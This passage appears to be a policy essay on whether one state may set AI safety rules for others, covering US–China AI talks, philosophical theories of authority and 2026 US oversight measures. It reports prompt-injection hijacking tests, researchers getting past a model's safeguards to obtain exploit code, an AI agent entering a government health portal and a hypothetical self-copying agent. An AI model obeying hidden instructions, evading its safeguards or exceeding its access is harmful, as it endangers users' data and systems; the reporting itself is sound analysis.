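The two governments held their first official AI dialogue in May 2024, under President Biden, but Xiao recalls that they then held no further official talks on AI for two years. The new dialogue depends heavily on the two presidents, and the American president has less power than he had in September because Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship once the new Congress meets in January, when the tariff truce also expires.

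Each side also suspects the other's motives. Wu thinks Washington may be using dialogue to delay China's progress in AI. Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous, and China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The new chip rule will not have reassured Beijing. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the Nvidia scandal had probably reduced the chance of safety talks because China no longer knew whom in Washington to deal with.

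Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree to. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid restraints. A modest channel might survive where an ambitious treaty might not, because it doesn't weaken either side's position in the race. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high if the two governments protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

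### Third states

The incident channel connects only the United States and China, but AI accidents can happen to any government. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, and a message from Washington to Beijing would not have helped Australia. Australia has since agreed to its own dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, days after signing the American supply-chain declaration, according to The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. The editorial also notes that Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO.

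China Daily complained in September that American companies' plans to coordinate resembled a club whose founders had written the membership rules before announcing the guest list. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* also quotes the newspaper as saying that a safety framework "that excludes China is not quite global". Brazil or Nigeria could make the same objection to an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

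Supporters can answer that the two governments would bind only themselves, and that fewer escaped agents would make everyone safer. This is true when they agree to restrain themselves, but they could also make bargains at other countries' expense. They might keep a dangerous software flaw secret while their own engineers fixed it, leaving hospitals elsewhere exposed. Under mutual sabotage, a data centre in Malaysia that trained a Chinese or American model could become a target, regardless of the Malaysian government's view of the project.

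Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. Washington and Beijing could promise to warn any country that an incident affects, and to publish safety methods that reveal no secrets. Liu wants mature safety tools to become public goods, and Li, in her *中美AI博弈*, proposes that the two countries support computing infrastructure and training in developing countries through the UN. Both ideas would spread the benefits of an agreement, but Washington and Beijing would still decide its terms.

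## What could give one state authority over the rest

Governments regulate their own companies, and nobody expects them to ask foreigners for permission. If Congress required every AI developer in California to pass a hacking test before releasing a model, those developers would have the same duty to comply as they have under American tax or food law. Brazilians cannot vote in congressional elections, so a law meant to bind them would need further justification.

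American rules often affect foreigners without binding them. If Washington stops a release, a clinic in Nairobi goes without the model, but it has no new duty and may look for another one. Chip licences come closer to binding foreigners. The November 2026 rule applies to whoever sells the chips, yet a Malaysian data-centre owner who wants them may have to turn away Chinese customers. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States does bind foreigners, because it gives orders about goods that a foreign company made in its own factory. A defender could reply that the company consented to this by buying American tools. The Action Plan's proposed tariffs on allies that "backfill" would press other governments to change their own laws. Washington therefore needs a special defence when it decides what foreigners must do, rather than what Americans may make or sell.

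The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes three senses of political authority. In the first, a state is morally permitted to issue and enforce its rules. In the second, it can also create duties for others, much as a promise creates a duty for the person who makes it. In the third and fullest sense, it has a right to rule, so its subjects owe it obedience. A state needs only the first kind of authority to refuse to sell chips, but it needs the second to oblige other states to test their models its way.

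Suppose state A has the best safety tests in the world, which correctly classify 90 of every 100 models. The regulator in state B, a smaller democracy, classifies 70 correctly. A announces that nobody in B may release a model that has not passed A's tests. B's citizens would be safer if everyone obeyed, but do they have a duty to obey?

### Consent

B's banks and hospitals use A's models, and A could argue that B has thereby agreed to A's rules. The philosopher A. John Simmons set conditions for tacit consent, which people give through behaviour rather than words. Everyone must understand the behaviour as consent, it must be clear how and when to give it, consenting must not be difficult, and the consequences of refusing must not be too harmful. A hospital that accepts a chatbot's licence terms agrees to terms for that chatbot, and nobody would understand it to be agreeing that A may regulate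 the models B's universities build.

Refusal also has serious consequences. David Hume compared people who supposedly consent to a government by staying in its territory to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. He can leave only by jumping into the sea, so staying aboard does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. B is in a similar position if refusing would force its hospitals to switch off their diagnostic systems.

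A might answer that people often bind themselves to avoid something terrible, as when they buy health insurance or when soldiers promise to lay down their arms if the enemy spares them. We think such promises are binding, but an insurer does not cause the illness, whereas A controls the supply it threatens to cut off. The soldiers' promise is harder to distinguish from B's, because the enemy they make it to is also the one threatening them. Still, they promise one definite act, while B would be promising to follow whatever rules A makes later.

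A formal treaty would remove the doubt about whether B had agreed to anything, but not the pressure on B to agree. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that a weak democracy hardly joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily, since staying out would cost it so much. They add that a government that systematically abuses its citizens has no legitimacy to pass on, so its signature cannot create a duty for those citizens. But they also reject requiring every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto.

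B's consent would help justify another state's authority over it if B knew the terms, had a tolerable alternative and could withdraw after reasonable notice. A Chinese open-weight model that B's hospitals could run themselves might be such an alternative. This is a problem for supporters of American primacy, because the more completely one country dominates the supply of AI, the less its customers' consent can justify its authority.

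### Better judgement

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought of authority as a service to those who obey. Under his "normal justification thesis", a person should normally treat instructions as binding if following them would help her act on the reasons she already has better than deciding for herself would. The instructions must be based on those same reasons, and they replace her own weighing of the case, whereas advice is only one more thing for her to weigh.

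The numbers for A and B show why that replacement makes sense, even though it may look irrational. If the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 34 of every 100 models, and A will be right on 27 of these and B on 7. A regulator in B who overrules A whenever she disagrees will be right on only 70 of every 100 models, whereas she would be right on 90 if she always deferred to A. Raz would let her make exceptions for clear errors, such as a test that A ran on the wrong model.

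This is probably the best argument for following American tests, and it is strong for a country with no evaluators of its own. But it has to be made separately for each country and each subject. Britain has its own AI Security Institute and might gain little by deferring. One country might also know more than another about hacking but less about how a model behaves in the other's language. Raz himself doubted that states have authority over everyone and everything they claim to govern, and his thesis gives even less support to a single standard for the world.

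A's instructions must also be based on reasons that B already has. A test for pathogen design probably meets this condition, since B's citizens do not want a pandemic either. CAISI's check of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points might not, since B may have other priorities. Some choices are also worth making for oneself even if someone else would choose better, such as choosing a present for a parent. Raz called this the independence condition. What a chatbot may tell schoolchildren about their country's history could be such a choice for B, but whether it may help someone make a virus is not.

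B also has to know that A's tests are better. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby asks whether Raz's account contains an unstated condition that people must reliably believe the authority meets the other conditions. If it does, even a good secret test cannot create a duty for B, because B cannot tell it from a bad one.

Even a test that B can check may not give A all the authority it wants. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient reason to believe he is ill, but the doctor cannot order him to take the medicine. Similarly, B's parliament could adopt A's verdicts under its own law, get the same 90 right answers, and remain free to stop if the tests became worse. An order from A adds something only where many states need to act together, for instance if each would hold back a risky type of model as long as the others did too. Raz regarded such coordination as a major source of political authority,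 but a competent joint office could coordinate states as well as A could.

Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, denies that good judgement gives anyone the standing to demand obedience. An investor may do better by following her financial adviser's advice, but she does not owe him an apology if she ignores it. Raz replied that a duty to follow instructions need not be owed to the person who gives them. This defends his theory, but it would leave A with no right of its own to B's obedience.

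Thomas Christiano gives the example of a man who opposes the Nazis and takes a job running one of their weapons factories because he will do it badly. By following orders he slows the production of weapons, which he has reason to do, so on Raz's thesis the Nazis would seem to have authority over him. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the thesis also fails as a test of whether a democracy's authority is legitimate, and objects that it cannot deny legitimacy to a rational, expert dictator. *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this as a stronger objection than the complaint that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may order.

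Other critics think rulers need a special bond with the people they rule. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, considers whether consent or membership of a community could create one. This criticism is more serious when the authority is foreign, because A's officials and B's citizens lack even the shared institutions that connect citizens to their own government.

### Institutional quality

Buchanan and Keohane start from the institution that makes the rules. They had bodies such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in mind, and looked for a standard that people could accept even while they disagreed about global justice. For such a body to have a right to rule, its officials must be morally justified in making rules and seeking compliance. Those subject to the rules must also have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, that does not depend on liking each rule.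 The conditions are roughly these:

- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent.
- The institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- It keeps to its own procedures and professed goals.
- It gives outsiders the information to check its conduct, and lets them challenge its goals and the choice of people to whom it answers.

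A's testing agency could meet several of them. Its tests violate nobody's rights, and they make B safer than it would be with no tests. But A's claim to rule alone would be weaker if A and B could run the same tests together at little extra cost, with inspectors from both. The joint exercises of the international testing network suggest that joint testing is feasible.

A's agency would also answer to the wrong people. Democratic governments exist to serve their own citizens, and Buchanan and Keohane see these governments' tendency to disregard foreigners as a defect that global institutions should correct. Their example is the World Bank, which was highly accountable, but chiefly to its biggest donors, so more accountability of that sort would not have helped the borrowers. If A's tests missed faults that appear in B's language, A's voters might never notice, and A's agency would have little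 reason to pay for a fix.

Secrecy makes this worse. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, so the buyer can reasonably assume the worst. There is some excuse for keeping a hacking test secret, since a full list of targets could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But A could let a few of B's engineers examine the test in confidence. The American order of June 2026 gives foreign governments no right to examine its classified test.

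*The politics of legitimacy* (2010) criticises Buchanan and Keohane for treating political disagreement as a problem of knowledge. One state may have every document it wants and still disagree with another about whether open-weight models are worth the risk. More information about the dangers will not settle how to weigh them against cheap access, so someone would still have to decide.

### Necessity

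If an untested model in state B could help someone start a pandemic, state A may argue that it cannot wait for B's agreement. Philosophers call this kind of argument functionalist. On this view, some ends are so urgent that a state may rule without consent if its rule is necessary to achieve them. The view is attractive here because one careless government could put everyone else in danger if consent were always required.

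Simmons objects with the example of a state that annexes part of its neighbour, then keeps order and treats everyone there fairly. Most people still feel that the annexation is wrong. A functionalist can reply that they feel this because they imagine the violence and injustice that real annexations bring. Anna Stilz instead explains it by people's interest in living under institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities. She does not extend the protection of this interest to those who reject the basic requirements of justice. On her view, B could refuse A's rule because it preferred a safe system of its own, but it would have a much weaker case if it refused to take any precautions against engineered viruses.

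A's claim depends heavily on its being the only state that can run the tests. It might have the only engineers with the skills, or the only computers large enough. But if A could lend B the equipment and train its staff, and chooses not to, then A has helped to create the necessity on which it relies. Buchanan and Keohane warn against assuming that an institution has a duty to provide something just because it can, so perhaps A need not share. But if it doesn't, it can't demand obedience on the ground that B has no alternative.

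Paying for other states' protection does not by itself give A the right to command them. Hegemonic stability theory at most explains why a leading state might be the only one willing to fund protection for everyone. A could add that B would be free-riding if it took the protection and ignored the rules. Robert Nozick answered this kind of argument with the example of neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker. He argued that enjoying the broadcasts does not oblige someone to take a turn. Protection from a pandemic matters far more than entertainment, so B may well owe something, but its fair share could be money or engineers rather than obedience.

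Necessity is more convincing in an emergency. If an AI agent in one of B's data centres were copying itself into hospital networks in ten countries and B could not stop it, A would probably do no wrong by disabling the agent without permission. But A would be permitted to act only once, and would not gain the power to write B's rules for the following year. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar exception for institutions that fail some of their conditions. Such an institution might still be legitimate if there were no workable alternative and life without it would be bad enough, but it must be able and willing to correct its faults.

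### Three changes to the case

The four grounds give different answers when A's conduct or B's rights change.

| Ground | A may change the tests at will | A exempts its own army | B may inspect and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Survives if B accepted this power and can leave | Survives if B knew | Survives; B is better informed but no freer to refuse |
| Better judgement | Survives while A's tests remain better | Survives | Survives and becomes stronger |
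| Institutional quality | Fails | Weaker | Survives and becomes much stronger |
| Necessity | Survives only for changes the danger requires | Fails if the army's models pose the same danger | Survives if urgent orders take effect before the appeal |

B could knowingly give A the power to change the tests, as members of a club agree to follow rules that the club has yet to make, but B's consent would have limits. John Locke held that nobody can authorise a ruler to enslave or deliberately impoverish them, and a new test that no developer from B could ever pass might come close to that limit. If A's authority rested instead on its better judgement, each change would need its own justification, and B's duty to follow the tests would end if they became worse than its own. B might not notice when that happened if A never explained its changes. Buchanan and Keohane would require public reasons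 for each change and a chance to contest it.

The exemption for A's army exposes a weakness in Raz's account. A's verdicts on B's civilian models are as accurate as before, so B's developers still do better by following them, but most people would feel that A had lost some of its right to lecture B. Buchanan and Keohane's condition about professed goals captures this feeling. They cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the IMF relaxed enforcement for countries with rich and powerful patrons. If A says its rules protect everyone but excludes its own riskiest projects, B can doubt both A's honesty and its competence. The argument from necessity is weakened most if a runaway military model could do as much damage as a civilian one, because A would be demanding sacrifices from B while leaving an equal danger unaddressed at home.

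Inspection and appeal help in most respects, but much depends on who hears the appeal. If A's own officials hear it and can ignore the result, B gains little beyond information. If A instead promised to accept the decisions of a panel with members from A, B and elsewhere, B would have some control and A would no longer rule alone.

### Domination

Even if A made excellent rules and never abused its position, B would still be at A's mercy. Philip Pettit's political theory is built on this point. In the standard illustration, a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could change his mind. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) applies the idea to whole peoples. He wants a world in which no people is dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation.

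In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit sorts theories of state legitimacy by whether they appeal to the benefits of a state's rule, its merits or the will of those it rules. He argues that only control by the governed protects them from domination. Arguments from better judgement and necessity both appeal to benefits, so on this view they cannot justify A's rule by themselves. Consent appeals to B's will, but if B agrees once and then loses all influence, it has only chosen who will dominate it. B's officials would have to be careful what they said about A's trade policy in case A delayed the next chip licence, even if A never delayed one.

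A defender of A can reply that B faces domination anyway. Without A's rules, a reckless company could endanger B's citizens whenever it chose, and B might come to depend on China's government instead. The reply has some force, since Pettit objects to corporate power too, but it only shows that someone must restrain AI companies. If A restrained them and B had a binding right of appeal, B would have protection from the companies and some from A.

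Pettit's principle may not protect every state, because on his account only states that represent their people can object to domination from outside. Brazil would therefore have a stronger claim to protection than China. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges this restriction and argues for a more inclusive republican theory of international law. Even if the Chinese government's complaints could be set aside, a defense of a universal standard would still need to show what obligation, if any, Chinese citizens have to follow rules made in Washington.

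### A say for everyone affected

Pettit objects to unchecked power over people, whether or not they are formally subject to it. Robert Goodin asks who should take part in a decision. A common view is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin pointed out that this is circular if it means everyone the decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote. Patients in Uruguay have an interest in whether A tests for attacks on hospital networks, whatever A decides, because they gain protection if it does and may suffer if it doesn't.

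Goodin concluded that the principle should cover everyone who might be affected by any available option, which would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. He knew this was impractical and considered substitutes, such as limiting what decision-makers may do to outsiders and compensating those they harm. For AI, a dangerous model's country of origin might have to pay for the damage abroad. But compensation is no use after a large enough disaster, and many poorer countries would prefer a say beforehand.

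Equal votes might not be fair either. A country whose hospitals all depend on AI has more at stake in a test for medical models than one that hardly uses them. On Christiano's theory, law made by equal votes despite unequal stakes would be illegitimate, as Lefkowitz (2016) notes in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*. Agreements between states avoid some of this problem because each state can consider its own stake before it joins, but they also leave the largest states free to stay out. Buchanan and Keohane do not require, at least for now, that everyone affected take part in evaluating an institution, but they expect opportunities to take part to grow if their standard is adopted.

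The practical objection to requiring consultation is that it takes time. Suppose state A discovers on Monday that a published model can break into water-treatment plants, and expects attacks by Friday. A body of 193 states, which needed a contested vote to appoint scientific advisers, could not agree on a response by then. If A has to wait because state B has a right to be consulted, people in B may lose clean water.

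But states could agree in advance on what counts as an emergency and what A may do about it, so that B does not need to take part in every decision when A makes it. A could issue an order, tell B at once, and justify the order within 30 days to a panel on which B had a seat. The order would lapse if the panel rejected it. This answers most of the objection for sudden dangers. It works less well where no rules exist yet, because negotiating them could take years, and states that disliked A's temporary orders might drag out the talks. A would then have to choose between letting a useful protection expire and ruling B without authority.

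### Acceptance in 25 countries

A would find it easier to exercise authority over B if B's citizens trusted A. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) gives some idea of how far people in 25 countries across North and Latin America, Europe, the Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa trust the United States, China, the European Union and their own governments to regulate AI. According to IT-Online, Pew surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and ran two separate surveys in the United States. The fieldwork abroad ended before the American AI Action Plan came out.

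The figures below are medians of the national results. The row for people's own countries comes from Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025), and the other rows come from Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025).

| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
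| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Countries varied widely around the medians. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while most Europeans did not. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their own country and 47 per cent did not, while 43 per cent trusted the EU. In India, 89 per cent of people trusted their own government, so their trust in the United States does not suggest that they want it to take their government's place.

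Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* repeats the 2025 medians for the three powers, according to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua. It also reports that only 31 per cent of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. This is so far below Pew's 44 per cent that it probably comes from a different survey question. The 2025 results are a poor guide to opinion after the attack on Hugging Face or the new chip controls.

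Acceptance matters partly because, as Buchanan and Keohane point out, international institutions need public support to work. A regulator that few people trust will find it harder to get their governments to cooperate. Stilz also treats widespread distrust as a sign that an institution does not reflect the judgements of those it governs. The American figures count against the claim that the world has already accepted American leadership on AI rules.

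Higher figures would still not have established a right to rule. Pew asked whether people trusted each power to regulate AI effectively, and someone can think American regulators are competent without wanting them to overrule her own parliament. The answers also varied with people's general opinion of the country they were rating. In Turkey, 57 per cent of those who liked the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12 per cent of those who did not. Few of these people can have examined America's AI tests, so many were probably judging its foreign policy or culture.

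Philosophers distinguish a belief in someone's right to rule from the right itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* traces the purely descriptive use of "legitimacy" to the sociologist Max Weber, who called a regime legitimate if people believed in it. By that definition, a government could become legitimate through good propaganda. Relying on belief is also difficult when people trust more than one state. Most Kenyans surveyed trusted the United States to regulate AI, and more trusted China than distrusted it. If Washington and Beijing gave Kenya's hospitals contradictory orders, those results would not establish which order the hospitals should obey.

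## Whom the American framework protects

The US government has built most of its current oversight of frontier models since June 2026, and nearly all of it is voluntary. An executive order created a way to test models before release, an accord committed six companies to audits, and a task force now coordinates the agencies. Kenyans and Turks depend on this oversight, whether or not they trust it, whenever they use an American model. How well it serves them depends on whose safety takes priority, who may see the results, and whether anyone abroad can object to a decision.

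### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* treats the order as a response to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April had found thousands of unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers. The order's stated aims are national. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump promises an "America First cybersecurity effort" that will enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance".

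Under the order, the Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure may join. The clearinghouse should confirm that each reported flaw is real, keep agencies from repeating the same search, decide how urgent the repair is and help distribute it. Trump also told officials to give more defensive tools to state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, including access to the most capable models where appropriate, but the order does not mention hospitals or banks abroad.

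Models go through the voluntary review described earlier, which uses a classified hacking test to decide which ones are "covered". The government gets 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Officials and the developer together choose "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

A bank chosen for early access might have several weeks to repair its software before attackers can use a similar model, while a bank left out starts on the day of release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order contains no criteria for selecting partners. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this discretion against companies in conflict with the administration. As executive orders usually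 do, this one states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so neither a rejected American bank nor a foreign one could rely on it in court.

The review may also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that major developers could decline to take part, that officials could define "covered" too narrowly, or that 30 days could be too short. It adds that the order provides no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

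### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed rules for the review by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They have kept the rules from the public. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to release them, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the next day that he had not.

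Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, fewer of the developer's employees may use it, and logs record everyone who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, which makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to change a model that fails.

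The framework excludes open-weight models. An American company could therefore publish the parameters of a model that is good at hacking without offering it for review. Many foreign users, especially those who cannot afford closed models, would then be running a model that the government had never tested under the framework. Nobody can recall the copies of a model once it is public, which makes reluctance to restrict public models understandable but is also a reason to test models before publication, when a developer can still fix or withhold them.

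Publishing the rules for choosing trusted partners would not help anyone cheat on a hacking test, so the case for keeping the test secret does not cover the whole framework. The Next Web notes that only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but still unpublished. Nolan (2026) reports critics' concern that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race.

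Allied governments don't know whether they could qualify as trusted partners. When Axios asked about this for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. Australia or Japan might hope for an invitation, but without published rules they would have no basis for complaint if none came.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

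CAISI used to publish many of its findings, which made it more useful to foreigners than a classified review could be. Its duties are to protect against cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to support American technology abroad. In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models and advising agencies. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model published that month, so the halt was probably incomplete or temporary.

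CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, which NIST published in September 2025, shows how one report can serve both purposes. CAISI compared three of the Chinese company's models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

One group of tests measured hijacking, as when an AI agent sorting a user's email opens a message with hidden instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger, and follows them. According to NIST's summary, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The same model did far worse than the American ones in the jailbreaking test that Anthropic cites.

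An office manager in Lagos or Beijing could use these results, because she would not want her AI assistant to leak passwords whichever country it came from. But three of the four American models are closed, so their makers can place filters around them, while a downloaded DeepSeek model has only its built-in protection unless the user adds more. A buyer can therefore use the results to judge how safe the products are as supplied, but they are weaker evidence of how carefully each company trained its model.

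CAISI also measured how often models repeated what it judged to be inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models did. That ratio alone is not enough to tell how common the problem is, since it could mean 8 answers in 100 against 2, or 80 against 20.

Testers have good reason to look for distortions in Chinese models, because Chinese rules require public chatbots to respect the party's political limits, and a student in Nairobi who asks about the Tiananmen Square killings deserves an accurate answer. But a test that covers only one government's falsehoods will make models from other countries appear more truthful than they may be. To create a standard that other countries could share, testers could ask every model about disputed claims from Washington, Beijing, Moscow and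 Delhi, and have historians from several countries mark the answers. They should also publish these results separately from the security tests, since a model can be wrong about Taiwan and still be hard to hijack.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its aims are broader than those of the June order. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as wanting "a positive future for the American people and the world". Each company promised four layers of control:

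- monitoring of its models during training and use, for dangers such as cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access to computers;
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single test method. If six auditors use six different methods, nobody can tell whether a model that passed one audit is safer than a model that failed another. The companies did promise to meet regularly and develop shared standards.

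The accord's signers took a step towards carrying out these promises on 3 December, when they met members of the administration's task force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By that date they will also "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. The reported commitments do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

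In October, Trump placed the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, describes its task as coordinating federal work so that America keeps leading the world in AI. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). His list did not include foreign governments. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the force began with a 120-day timetable and told laboratories to report incidents.

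In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and civil cases. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the department as wanting American leadership "safeguarded against compromise". The department also aims to preserve public safety, and a foreign fraud victim could benefit if American prosecutors caught the criminals.

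Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows the model from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Such an organisation could give the six companies a common test more quickly than Congress could. But its members would be judging their own products, and foreign customers would have no vote.

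The table shows what each part of the framework provides to a hospital in Nairobi that uses American software and an American AI model.

| Part | Possible protection | What the hospital may see |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review | A safer model, if the developer takes part and fixes what officials find | Neither the test nor the framework |
| Clearinghouse | Repairs to software that Americans also use | Repairs that the software's maker publishes |
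| CAISI's evaluations | A warning about insecure models | Whatever CAISI is allowed to publish |
| Accord | Better controls on the models of six companies | No guaranteed access to audits |

None of the four gives the hospital a way to appeal. This matters little for CAISI's evaluations, which the hospital can ignore, but it matters much more when an American decision cuts off the hospital's access to a model.

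### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department required a licence for two of the most capable AI models ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licences under its review. Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

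Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business sells access to Anthropic's models, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the next 24 hours as a scramble.

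On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" in the world, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

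The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules about "deemed exports". Under these rules, showing a controlled chip design to a foreign engineer in California counts as an export to the engineer's country. Whether the same reasoning applies to a hosted AI model is unsettled. A lawyer in Paris who uses Fable 5 receives its answers, but the model stays on the company's servers. Rasser cites an analysis in the Harvard Law Review that makes this point about models on American servers. The government could reply that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves dangerous technology, but that is a better reason to control those answers than to stop the lawyer from using the model to summarise a contract.

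Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought the first lawsuit against the order on 23 June, arguing that no law authorized the government to issue it. The government lifted the controls a week later, but in late July Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. It reported that many less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order blocked foreigners' access to Fable 5 but not to the ability that had caused the alarm. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Rasser warns against presuming its claims are correct. But he also writes that it remained unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's findings before the government acted on them.

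Some observers saw the order as retaliation. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the military use of its models, and a senior Pentagon official publicly called Amodei a liar. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his argument does not depend on it. Even if the evidence was sound, officials had no agreed way to judge it and few options between doing nothing and cutting off most of the world.

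The controls lasted 18 days. During that time Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless programming questions more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the models were already well protected before the shutdown, although the new classifier closed a gap.

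The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. The foreign partners of Anthropic's security programme waited longer for Mythos 5 because the company was still negotiating wider access with the government. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Developers who take part in the voluntary review now have reason to question whether they could decline it.

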